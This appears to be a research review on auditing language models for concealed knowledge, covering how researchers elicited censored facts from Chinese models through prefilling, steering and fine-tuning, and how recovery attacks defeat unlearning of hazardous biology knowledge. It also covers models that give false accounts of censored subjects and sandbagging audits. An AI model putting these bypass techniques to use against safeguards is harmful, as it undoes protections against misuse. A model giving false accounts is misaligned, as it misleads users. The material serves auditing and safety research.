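Casademunt and colleagues tested models whose own developers had made them conceal information. They started from 12 subjects that China censors, including the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the COVID-19 outbreak, and generated 80 questions about each. They kept the 100 questions that Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered least accurately. They used ten of these to adjust the techniques and the other 90 for the test.

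For each question, they collected factual claims from 20 answers by GPT-4.1 mini, an American model. They removed duplicates and had another American model check the rest, which left more than 1,500 facts. One is that police detained the writer Liu Xiaobo in 2008 for his part in "Charter 08", a manifesto for democratic freedoms. The questions are the ones Qwen3-32B answered worst, so the scores describe its most heavily censored subjects and not its knowledge of China in general.

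Casademunt and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The first scores each reply separately for accuracy, the share of the facts it mentions, and whether it refuses or contradicts a fact. The second, which they call interrogation, pools ten replies to the same question, as an auditor might, and classifies each fact as mentioned, contradicted or never mentioned. Pooling recovered a much larger share of the facts, even without any special elicitation technique. Qwen3-32B mentioned 45 per cent of the facts in an average reply and 69 per cent over ten, while a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, went from 14 to 26 per cent.

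The next table gives the pooled results as percentages of all the facts.

| Technique | Qwen3-32B: mentioned | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: mentioned | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Prefilled user's message | 53.6 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Prefilled reply | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| Anti-refusal intervention | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
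| Earlier questions and answers in the prompt | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Plain text without the chat format | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Fine-tuning on honesty | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |

Prefilling the user's message had been the best technique for the planted secrets, but it was the worst here. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words that revealed nothing. The larger one completed the user's message and then wrote a reply, which was almost always still censored. An auditor who had chosen a technique based on the experiments with planted secrets would have done worse than by simply asking.

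Prefilling the reply helped, but less than it had with the hidden instruction or the user's gender. One likely reason is that these models have learned to give false accounts as well as to refuse, and a false account can follow the auditor's opening as easily as a true one.

In the smaller model, the anti-refusal intervention cut refusals from 18 per cent of single replies to under 1 per cent, but the share of replies containing a falsehood rose from 45 to 58 per cent. In Qwen3-32B, that share fell from 37 to 23 per cent. Removing refusals can therefore lead to true answers or to more false ones, depending on what else the developer taught the model.

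Two of the more successful techniques seem to work by moving the model out of the situation in which it learned to censor. Sensitive questions would normally come at the start of a conversation. When Casademunt and colleagues put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive one, Qwen3-32B mentioned 86 per cent of the facts. It also became more honest when random chat came first instead, so much of the effect came from having a conversation already under way. The other technique drops the chat format and presents the question inside ordinary text for the model to continue.

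### Why unrelated training shows that the facts were already there

Fine-tuning produced the largest gain for the smaller model, raising the share of facts it mentioned over ten replies from 26 to 73 per cent. The training examples did not teach the model those facts, because they had nothing to do with the censored subjects. In the chosen set, an assistant answers a question, sometimes deceptively. The user then asks whether that answer was fully honest and unbiased, and the assistant replies truthfully. Qwen3-32B wrote the truthful replies, so they could not have introduced facts from an American model.

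In the training conversations, an assistant admits to giving bad advice on other subjects, so a model cannot learn from them why the police detained Liu Xiaobo. If it gives the reason after this training, it must have learned it earlier. Luck is also a poor explanation, because the questions are open-ended. A model that had only become more talkative might mention more facts by chance, but it should also contradict more, and the share of contradicted facts fell from 44 to 20 per cent.

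The reason the training worked is less clear. Casademunt and colleagues found that training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of chat examples with no focus on honesty, also made replies more truthful. When they had DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rewrite its answers, the benefit disappeared. They suggest that fine-tuning may partly undo the censorship training, or that the original examples pass on some of the outlook of whoever wrote them.

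In Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning added less than nine percentage points, and three techniques that needed fewer resources did better. Even in the smaller model, 37 per cent of single replies still contained a falsehood after fine-tuning, and no other technique eliminated falsehoods.

### Larger models and models that reason first

Results from small models don't always carry over to large ones, so Casademunt and colleagues repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Because these models were too large for them to fine-tune or to run with altered activations, the researchers used only the chat-free format and the earlier questions and answers, their best text-based techniques.

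Both techniques worked, and they worked better on DeepSeek-R1 than on the small models. Over ten replies, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 26 per cent of the facts when asked normally, 87 per cent in the chat-free format and 92 per cent after a series of unrelated questions. MiniMax-M2.5's share rose from 41 per cent to 92 and 87 per cent respectively. Qwen3.5-397B's rose less, from 40 per cent to 81 and 67 per cent. Larger models usually know more, so there may be more to recover. Casademunt and colleagues add that these models' censorship training may be weak.

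All three models write out their reasoning before they reply, and their developers did not train them to answer without it, which complicates prefilling. If an auditor skips the reasoning and prefills the reply, the model is in a situation it did not encounter in training. If the auditor lets the model reason first and then prefills the reply, the model may already have settled on a refusal or a false account.

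Prefilling the reasoning avoids the problem. Rager and colleagues got DeepSeek-R1 to talk about Tiananmen by starting its reasoning with "I know that". The auditor needs an interface that shows the reasoning and lets them add text to it. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers has this access.

### Recognising the false answers

An auditor who doesn't already know the facts needs some way to tell which answers to believe. Casademunt and colleagues therefore tested whether various methods could pick out false replies. They measured success by balanced accuracy, the average of two percentages:

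balanced accuracy = ½ × (false replies flagged as false + true replies accepted as true).

Guessing scores 50 per cent. The task included only replies that earlier scoring had rated clearly true or clearly false, which makes it easier than it would be in practice.

The simplest method was among the best. The researchers showed a censored model its own earlier reply as if another model had written it, and asked whether the reply was accurate. Qwen3-32B scored 86 per cent and the smaller model 83 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini, which is not censored in this way, scored 92 and 96 per cent on the same replies. The censored models could therefore recognise most of their own falsehoods, which is further evidence that they knew the facts.

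The results depended a good deal on how the researchers put the question. When they asked directly whether the model's last response contained anything inaccurate, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was still 75 per cent, but the smaller model's fell to 34 per cent, worse than guessing. The smaller model reported inaccuracies in 52 per cent of its true replies and only 21 per cent of its false ones, so an auditor who relied on those reports would have been more likely to trust a false reply than a true one.

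Casademunt and colleagues also trained probes on 306 pairs of examples, each containing the same true statement once after an instruction to be truthful and once after an instruction to give false information. These probes scored 71 per cent on Qwen3-32B and 83 per cent on the smaller model. Their errors were split very unevenly between flagging true replies and missing false ones. The probe flagged 43 per cent of the true replies as false on Qwen3-32B, but only 3 per cent on the smaller model. Probes take little compute to run, but an auditor could do as well or better with these models by asking the model itself.

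Good lie detection makes false denials much less of an obstacle, because an auditor can discard the answers that the model itself marks as false and look more closely at their subjects. But it can only check what the model has said, so it doesn't help with facts the model never mentions.

### Finding subjects that nobody listed

In both sets of experiments, the researchers already knew what the models were concealing. Auditors often don't know this, and a fixed list of questions covers only the subjects its writers thought of. Rager and colleagues built the Iterated Prefill Crawler, a program that searches for a model's forbidden subjects without such a list.

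The program starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and prefills the model's reply or reasoning with the beginning of a list of forbidden topics. It keeps up to ten of the topics the model adds and discards duplicates. Because the model might list a topic as forbidden merely because the prefill called for a list, the program tests each new topic separately, without the prefill. It has the model write six requests about the topic and then answer them. If the model refuses half or more, the program counts the topic as refused and uses it as a starting point for another round.

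Rager and colleagues first tried the crawler on Tulu 3, whose published training data gave them the right answers to check its results against. Within 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 of the 36 topics by the count in their results, or 31 according to their summary. Asking the model directly to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so prefilling hardly helped with a model that is open about what it refuses.

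By contrast, when the researchers asked a version of DeepSeek-R1 directly for its forbidden topics, it listed crimes and other familiar dangers but no political subjects. Using the crawler, they found that it also refused to discuss Taiwan, human rights, protests and the Chinese political system, among other topics. A text-only audit that relied on the model's own list would have missed this whole category of withheld knowledge.

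The researchers also noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often ended its reasoning as soon as it began and went straight to a refusal. In a sample of 300 replies, half of them refusals, the reasoning was empty in 96 per cent of the refusals. It was also empty before short, harmless answers and before longer ones that followed the official Chinese position, so only 60 per cent of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals. An auditor could use empty reasoning to decide which replies to look at again, but not as proof of concealment.

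The most surprising result came from R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. Perplexity had tested it on a fixed set of questions and found no censorship. The crawler found ten groups of subjects that the model refused to discuss when it ran in a compressed form, which stores each weight with less precision to save computing. The full-precision model refused none of them. Perplexity's public service was running the compressed form at the time, and the company fixed the problem in April 2025. The retraining had evidently suppressed the refusals so weakly that a slight change in the weights could bring them back. Auditors therefore need to test the exact form of the model that the public will use, even if the developer regards another form as equivalent.

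The crawler has limits in audits of dangerous knowledge. Rager and colleagues note that it can find only what a model can put into words. A model may refuse every question on a subject without being able to name that subject as forbidden. The crawler also looks for refusals, so it would probably miss a subject on which the model gives fluent false answers, as the Qwen models often do. Even when the crawler finds a subject the model refuses to discuss, the auditor still has to find out whether the model knows anything about it.

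### What access the auditor needs

Anyone with a model's weights can always write the start of its reply. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* found this technique, called prefilling, consistently effective against all major open-weight models of its time. Refusal training therefore does little to obstruct audits of these models.

Auditors of models with private weights depend on what the company's interface allows. Rager and colleagues could run their crawler on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 because Anthropic's interface accepted prefilled replies, while the interfaces of OpenAI, Google and xAI did not. Anthropic has since restricted prefilling, which protects the public but also takes the tool away from outside auditors who have only public access. A company can easily fix this by allowing prefilling only for auditors.

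Auditors who can only exchange text with a model can still ask a question ten times, demand a single letter for an answer, or put the sensitive question after a run of harmless ones. Asking harmless questions first more than tripled the share of facts that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned. But with the same approach, Qwen3.5-397B still omitted or misstated about a third of the facts, and the approach has not been tested on a model trained specifically to resist it. An auditor who controls a refusal-trained model's reply or weights can therefore expect to recover much of what the model knows about any subject they think to test. An auditor with only text access can show that the model knows something, but has weak grounds for reporting that it doesn't.

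## Unlearned models: how much knowledge returns, and under which tests

Refusal training mostly changes how a model begins its reply, so an auditor can often get past it by writing the first words of the reply. Unlearning is supposed to leave the model unable to answer even then. Unlearned models score close to chance on multiple-choice tests of the forbidden subject, but the score depends heavily on how an auditor tests them. The same model can get 26 per cent on one test and 66 per cent on another.

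### What unlearning changes inside a model

The main methods all train a finished model further on a forget set and a retain set. They differ in their loss, the number that training minimizes. In ordinary training, the loss for each token is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token after "The capital of France is" is "Paris", the loss is about 0.1 when the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and about 6.9 when it gave 0.001.

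Gradient difference reverses this loss for the forget set. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) gives the formula as

total loss = −(average loss on the forget set) + λ × (average loss on the retain set),

where λ sets how much the retained material counts. Training now lowers the total by making the forget set's text less likely and the retain set's text more likely. As the model gets worse at predicting biology text, its choice among four biology answers sinks towards a guess. The trouble is that −log(p) has no upper limit. Training can always lower the total by making the forbidden text still less likely, and the damage spreads to other text. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used a related method called LLMU to remove biology from Zephyr, the small model in the original RMU experiments.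 The model's perplexity on ordinary web text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 7.9 to about two billion.

RMU works on the activations instead of the output probabilities. The developer picks a random direction u, and training then minimises, at one chosen layer,

total loss = ‖h_new(forget) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h_new(retain) − h_old(retain)‖².

Here h_old and h_new are the activations before and after the edit, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets how much the retained material counts. The first term is small only if every text on the forbidden subject produces nearly the same meaningless vector. The second term penalizes changes to the activations on other text. On a biology question, the later layers receive activations that carry little information about its content, so the model has no good basis for preferring one option.

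*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that developers can choose the target layer separately from the layers they train. Che and colleagues trained only layers 5, 6 and 7 of a 32-layer model. The weights in the other layers did not change, so any facts stored in them remained.

Circuit breaking grew out of RMU. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed it to interrupt harmful replies after they have begun. They found a random target unnecessary, and instead turned the new activations at right angles to the old ones:

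total loss = a × max(0, cos(h_old(harmful), h_new(harmful))) + b × ‖h_old(retain) − h_new(retain)‖.

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the maximum with zero means training gains nothing by turning the arrow past a right angle. During training, a falls to half its starting value while b rises from zero to that same value, so the emphasis shifts from disrupting the harmful material toward protecting the rest.

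The later layers again receive activations they cannot use, and the model tends to produce incoherent text. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prefilling got the original model to comply with 85 per cent of harmful requests and the circuit-broken model with 3 per cent. An auditor who relied on prefilling might wrongly conclude that the circuit-broken model lacked the knowledge.

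Łucki and colleagues found direct evidence that RMU can block access to facts without removing them. They ran Zephyr on questions about the forget set before and after RMU, and took the average difference in each layer's output as a direction. Subtracting these directions while the unlearned model ran raised its score on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9 to 64.7 per cent, against 64.4 for the original model. This did not change the weights, and one averaged direction per layer could hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions.

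The same technique raised a model trained to refuse these subjects to only 50.7 per cent, so the unlearned model was easier to audit than the refusing one for an auditor with access to the weights. Part of the difference may come from damage done by the refusal training, which lowered the model's general knowledge score by about eight points, while RMU lowered it by one.

### Eight methods against eleven attacks

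Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their forget set was 1,600 excerpts from the biology papers supplied with WMDP, and their retain set came from Wikipedia. Besides gradient difference, RMU and circuit breaking, they tested five methods:

- RMU+LAT adds hostile disturbances to the activations during RMU training, so that the edit has to work in spite of them.
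- RepNoise pushes activations on the forget set towards random noise.
- ELM trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge.
- PB&J applies projections to the activations, chosen to harm performance on the forget set and little else.
- TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and trains the model to withstand it.

Five attacks changed only the text the model received. Four searched automatically for a helpful string of words, and the fifth was a short introduction written by hand. Each attack used one wording for all the questions, so it could not supply the answer to any particular one.

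The six tampering attacks changed the model itself. Two disturbed its activations, one deleted the 15 per cent of weights that seemed to matter least, and three fine-tuned it. One of those three used Wikipedia text. The other two used biology papers, one adjusting all the weights and the other only a small set of added weights.

The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions answered correctly. The results for each method come from the saved version that best combined forgetting with general ability. The last column gives the score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, where the original model scored 7.8 out of 10.

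| Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 70 | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 70 | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU+LAT | 70 | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 70 | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 70 | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 70 | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 70 | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
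| PB&J | 70 | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

RMU lowered the score from 70 to 26 per cent, a loss of 44 percentage points. The best tampering attack raised it back to 57 per cent, restoring 31 points, or about 70 per cent of the loss. The best input attack restored only 8 points, or 18 per cent of the loss. Tampering restored 91 per cent of the loss from circuit breaking and all of the loss from ELM. An auditor limited to text would have ranked circuit breaking among the most thorough methods, even though fine-tuning could recover most of the knowledge.

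The fine-tuning used few steps and little data. Che and colleagues say all the runs used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, although their list of settings includes some with 400 examples and up to 50 steps. The smallest run adjusted the weights once, using 64 excerpts from biology papers outside the forget set, and still raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Such training may also teach a model new knowledge as well as uncover what it knows. How far it does so is a separate problem, but one adjustment leaves little room for teaching.

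TAR appears to have resisted tampering better than the other methods, but its models were badly impaired. The best tampering attack raised its score only to 36 per cent, and just one of nine fine-tuning settings added more than ten points. TAR's MT-Bench score had already fallen from 7.8 to 1.2, and Che and colleagues found that its models often struggled to write fluently. No developer would release such a model, so its resistance is weak evidence about the models an auditor is likely to test.

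The loss of fluency does not fully explain TAR's result, however. Models trained with gradient difference were about as incoherent, yet their scores rose to 67 per cent. TAR also still scored 54 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 64 per cent for the original model, even though it had lost much of its ability to hold a conversation. Rehearsing against fine-tuning may therefore help, but in this experiment it damaged the model far too much.

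### What tampering reveals about a closed model

When users can only send text to a model, its auditor needs a way to anticipate prompts that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues therefore tested whether the success of tampering with a model could predict the success of input attacks that were not used in the tampering. Disturbing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia all tended to work best on the models where the input attacks also worked best.

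A stricter test used attacks that most of the researchers could not see, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Fine-tuning matched or beat these attacks on 60 of the 65 models, compared with 64 for the benchmark's own input attacks. The correlations were weaker, but deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia still helped predict which models the institute's attacks would work on.

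An auditor of a closed model can use this as a safety margin. If the model still scores near chance after serious attempts at fine-tuning, nobody is likely to find a prompt that raises its score much. Fine-tuning also takes little compute. Most of Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks needed at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes, while one of their prompt searches needed thousands of forward passes. Because three underlying factors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the eleven attacks' success, a few attacks of different kinds may reveal most of what the full set would.

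A high score after fine-tuning is harder to interpret. The RMU model scored 57 per cent, so it may be vulnerable, but the best prompt in the benchmark reached only 34 per cent. The true risk from text inputs alone could be anywhere between those two scores, or occasionally higher.

Later prompts may well close some of that gap. Łucki and colleagues adapted a standard search method to find a prompt opening that would keep an RMU-trained Zephyr from recognising a hazardous subject, and this raised the model's score to 53.9 per cent. They needed the weights to find the opening, but anyone could then use it as text. The standard version of the search had failed against RMU, so an auditor who relied on it would have overestimated RMU's effectiveness.

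Che and colleagues also found that success at tampering on WMDP was mostly a poor predictor of results on a different set of biology questions from the Institute. This matters for audits of real capabilities, because fine-tuning may give a cautious estimate for the test on which the auditor ran it but a poor one for a related task.

### Rewording the question

Auditors who can only exchange text with a model can still reword their questions. Doshi and Stickland tried this on models trained with RMU and LLMU. They translated the questions, turned them into poems, replaced technical terms and added five solved questions from unrelated subjects such as law or physics. In the most striking result, a Llama model trained with LLMU went from 3 to 37 per cent on the WMDP biology questions when they were asked in Hindi.

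Much of the twelvefold rise reflects the low starting score rather than recovered knowledge. The model started at 3 per cent, far below the 25 per cent that guessing would give, because Doshi and Stickland counted refusals and unusable replies as wrong. They had also generally selected models that scored under 20 per cent, which favours models that fail to answer. When this Llama model chose a letter in the original test, it was right 59 per cent of the time, and translation mainly got it to answer more often. For RMU, the best rewording reached 29 per cent on Zephyr and 21 per cent on Llama, which is no good evidence of recovered knowledge.

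Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, dealt with this problem by scoring unusable replies at 25 per cent, the level of chance. They tested the same eight methods as Che and colleagues. With RMU, only 40 per cent of the replies were a single valid letter, and about 40 per cent of those were correct. The expected total is

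0.40 × 40 + 0.60 × 25 = 31 per cent,

which agrees with the overall score of roughly 30. The low total therefore hid a group of questions on which the model did better than chance. One possible reason is that RMU had not fully taken hold on those questions.

Putting Hindi text unrelated to biology before the question raised an ELM-trained Zephyr's score to 57.3 per cent, close to the original model's 66.5. That text cannot have supplied the answers. No other unlearning method showed a comparable rise. Models trained with RMU, circuit breaking or PB&J resisted all the rewordings and kept most of their general ability. Those trained with TAR, gradient difference, RepNoise or RMU+LAT also resisted, but their general scores had fallen, and Jang and colleagues suspect that this partly explains their resistance.

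ELM also shows how easily a set of prompts can miss a weakness. Che and colleagues raised their ELM model's score only to 38 per cent with five optimised attacks, and they left translated questions out of the benchmark because these had failed in early trials. The two experiments used different base models, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an auditor could easily have tried several elaborate attacks without thinking to add a few lines of unrelated text.

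### Letting a program search for the prompt

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for prompts that draw out hidden answers. One language model writes many versions of a question, the unlearned model answers them, and a score measures how much of the hidden answer each response reveals. The program keeps the best versions, has the first model revise them, and repeats this for up to five rounds. It can try 4,220 prompts for a single question.

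The experiment applied the search to 100 WMDP biology questions and six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the ordinary questions, all six scored between 21 and 32 per cent. After the search, a model trained by direct imitation to reply "I don't know" reached 93 per cent, and another that learned the same reply through preference training reached 69. UNDIAL, which trains a model to copy its own predictions with the forbidden tokens made less likely, reached 85. NPO, which lowers the probability of forbidden answers relative to the original model, reached 60. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, reached only 33, and gradient difference reached 31.

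These figures probably overstate how much the models knew. The program is given the correct letter and adapts its wording to each question, so it may find a prompt that pushes the model towards that letter even if the model doesn't know the answer. With thousands of attempts and only four letters, some such prompts must exist. Che and colleagues required one wording for all questions to rule this out. An auditor could check by running the same search for a wrong letter, or on a model that never learned the subject. A high success rate in either test would mean that the search itself was producing the answers.

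The two resistant models give some reassurance on this point, because a program that could force any model to pick any letter should have worked on them too. But these models may simply respond less to changes of wording, as a badly damaged model might, which would make them look better than they are.

Resistance also depended on the subject. Rybak and colleagues ran a second experiment with the test from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which uses open questions about invented authors. The search extracted answers to 60 per cent of the questions from SimNPO, the most of any method, and to 36 per cent from NPO. Gradient difference again resisted best, at 8 per cent, followed by RMU at 16.5 per cent. The model was also smaller, so the subject was not the only difference between the experiments. But an auditor should not assume that a method that resisted prompts on one kind of knowledge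 will resist them on another.

Ordinary scores did not predict these results. NPO and SimNPO had almost the same accuracy on WMDP before the search, and fine-tuning restored their knowledge at similar rates, but the search succeeded nearly twice as often against NPO.

### Answers a model can recognise but not give

Changing the format of a question can matter more than changing its wording. Proud and Fram trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about places, and both refused all 159 direct questions. If an attacker removed the refusal, the models would name a plausible wrong place.

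The refusing models did much better when the researchers turned a smaller model's suggestions into yes-or-no questions and took the suggestion with the highest odds of "yes". When the true answer was among the suggestions, the refusing models chose it 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.2 per cent for the original Qwen3-8B. The refusal training had only slightly reduced the models' ability to recognise the answer.

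The candidate list limits what this proves. Over all 159 facts, the refusing models were right 83.7 per cent of the time, and the small model's most common suggestion was right 85.2 per cent of the time. The researchers had also looked at some of the facts while planning the experiment. If a fact is obscure, a small model might never suggest the true answer, so an auditor would have to add it to the list along with some convincing wrong ones.

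RMU produced a similar split. Proud and Fram tried 24 settings on two Qwen models, editing layer 9, 18 or 27. After the deepest edits, the models ranked the true completion of a sentence first only 47 to 60 per cent of the time. When they ranked the candidates by the probability of "yes" instead, the true answer came first for every fact tested in all eight runs. A likely reason is that the model has to retrieve a capital to name it, but only has to match the name when a yes-or-no question supplies it.

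All 24 settings damaged other abilities more than the researchers' limits allowed. This makes the result more worrying for an auditor, because even edits that heavy left the answers recognisable.

A third experiment used synthetic facts about film directors and a defence designed to mislead anyone who tries to delete the refusal direction. Proud and Fram trained 12 models this way, and five passed their initial checks. After they removed the refusals from all five, the models named the right director in 0 to 46 per cent of cases, compared with 57 to 61 per cent for undefended models. The five models still ranked the true director first among four candidates 94 to 99 per cent of the time, although an auditor might take the lower naming figures as a sign that the defence had destroyed knowledge.

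The high ranking scores show that these models could recognise the answers, but the comparison doesn't establish that the defence caused the gap between ranking and naming. The researchers measured the two on different questions, and they chose among attacks partly by requiring a ranking score of at least 90 per cent. They had also tuned the attack to stop refusals, and an attack tuned to recover facts might have raised the naming score.

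Proud and Fram also tried to make refusal harder to remove by repeatedly deleting a model's refusal directions during training. When they attacked the trained model by deleting its refusal directions, it still refused 89 to 100 per cent of questions, while an ordinary refusal-trained model stopped refusing altogether. But fine-tuning broke both kinds of model within eight steps, the fewest they tried. An auditor who had tested only the attack that the developer expected would have passed a model that fine-tuning could break.

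### A skill that comes back after eight examples

Skills are harder to test than facts because a model can write something that looks right but doesn't work. Proud and Fram tried to remove the programming language Perl from Qwen3-8B while leaving Python and Bash intact. They ran each program the model wrote and checked the results.

RMU was hard to control when applied to all 36 layers. In one closely monitored run, the share of Perl problems solved declined slowly from 93.9 per cent to 45.5, then fell to 11.4 within six training steps. In three of five later runs, Bash performance dropped too far before Perl reached the target. Adding Bash examples to the retain set did not help, and the same thing happened in all five new runs.

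Editing a single layer did less collateral damage. In all five runs, the model lost more than half of its Perl performance without exceeding the limits on other damage, so by the usual standards the edits succeeded. After fine-tuning on eight examples, all five models recovered at least half of what they had lost. For example, a model that had solved about 94 per cent of problems might fall to 41 per cent and recover to 67. Eight short examples can show a model what is wanted but are too few to teach it a programming language, so most of the skill must have survived the edit.

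Developers often monitor unlearning by the probability a model gives to correct text. For the same drop in that probability, models trained with RepNoise wrote 76 to 93 per cent fewer working programs than before unlearning, and models trained with NPO only 8 to 15 per cent fewer. An auditor therefore can't infer the loss of a skill from token probabilities, and has to run the code the model writes. The runs were not otherwise matched, so they don't show which method is better.

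Proud and Fram also tried to find where a model stores the target knowledge, hoping to delete it without changing anything else. None of four such methods clearly beat a less targeted edit. Edits made with one of them, PISCES, resisted attempts to recover the knowledge, but so did several edits to randomly chosen features, so the resistance may have had nothing to do with finding the right place.

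Another experiment reset the stored representations of 140 names in a very small model, and its recall of the related facts fell to 6 per cent. Copying in the representations from another model restored recall to 82 per cent. Much of this apparent recovery came from the donor model rather than from knowledge left in the reset one, since the same transplant raised recall from 3 to 60 per cent in a model trained without those names.

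### When rounding undoes the edit

Developers usually train a model's weights in a 32-bit format and release them in a 16-bit format called bf16, which has fewer possible values. Near 0.0123, bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart. If unlearning changes a weight of about that size by 0.00001, rounding returns it to where it started, while a change of 0.0001 survives. In general, rounding erases changes smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of a weight.

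Gentle unlearning makes many such small changes. Proud and Fram compared models during training with the 16-bit copies saved from them. The copies showed between about a seventh and a half of the unlearning seen in training, measured by the probability of correct Perl text. A developer who measured the model during training would have overstated how much the released version had forgotten. Proud and Fram also cite earlier work in which compressing the weights to four bits restored unlearned information, much as compression brought back the refusals in Perplexity's version of DeepSeek-R1.

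Rounding to 16 bits can also hide the recovery of a skill. After the weakest fine-tuning attack, which used eight examples and very small adjustments, 82 per cent of the recovered Perl performance disappeared when the researchers evaluated the model in 16 bits. The true share could be anywhere from about half to all of it. When they made the adjustments ten times larger, almost all of the recovery survived. Lower precision therefore offers no real protection, since an attacker can make larger adjustments or keep the model in 32 bits. But it could mislead an auditor who tried only a weak attack and tested the model in 16 bits.

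Comparing the weights directly cannot replace testing. In eight other models, which the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing, rounding erased about 40 per cent of the individual weight changes but hardly affected behaviour. An auditor needs to test the released version and also run recovery attacks at the highest precision an attacker could use.

### What would settle the matter

Auditors would have good reason to believe an unlearning method had removed knowledge if the model's score stayed low after changes to question format and numerical precision and after modest retraining, and its other abilities were intact. No method in these experiments met all of these conditions. RMU and circuit breaking resisted most rewordings, but fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. TAR resisted fine-tuning but left the model barely able to hold a conversation. Single-layer edits preserved other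 skills, but eight examples were enough to reverse them. The largest model tested has about eight billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models, which are far larger.

Passing such a test would mean little if the attacks were too weak. Proud and Fram faced this problem with one of their methods for locating knowledge. Their recovery attack could not restore even half of what ordinary RMU had removed from the same model, so they did not use it to judge the new method. Auditors could likewise first try each attack on a model known to conceal its knowledge. If the attack fails there, its failure on another model is no evidence that the knowledge was removed.

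Auditors also need to compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts. Maini and colleagues made this possible by inventing 200 authors, who could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They trained a model on 20 questions and answers about each author, had it unlearn some of the authors, and compared it with a model that had never been trained on those authors. None of the four basic unlearning methods they tried produced a convincing match. An auditor could use the same comparison to check a recovery attack. If fine-tuning on data that leaves out the tested facts restores the answers in the unlearned model but not in the other, the unlearned model still held the knowledge.

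## Whether fine-tuning finds hidden knowledge or teaches it

A model that answers correctly after fine-tuning may have learned the answer from the training, even from a single example. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on one record of successful play at noughts and crosses, and most of them then scored close to 100 per cent. The opponent was a program that always replied in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the recorded moves. The rise in score is therefore no evidence that the model could play well beforehand.

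Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score when the training data contains none of the tested facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 invented authors in TOFU. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Facts about one invented author shouldn't help with another, yet the score on the other questions rose significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to accidental patterns in the questions. If the right option tended to be the longest, for example, a model could learn to choose the longest option from any sample of the questions. An auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that the facts were still there.

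### What it would mean for a fact to be gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition of removal that doesn't depend on the model's answers. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949 and all the training text gives that year. A model trained there would have slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which of the two worlds the model came from. In symbols,

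I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the right answer, θ stands for the weights after training, and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Two training runs always differ a little by chance, and such differences don't count unless they depend on the answer.

Mutual information comes in bits. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely, full knowledge of the year is worth one bit. Suppose someone who studied the weights could name the right year 90 per cent of the time. The weights would then still hold at least

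1 + 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits,

even if the model itself answered no better than chance. The definition suits only questions that general knowledge can't settle. A model with no memory of the date could still rule out the Middle Ages.

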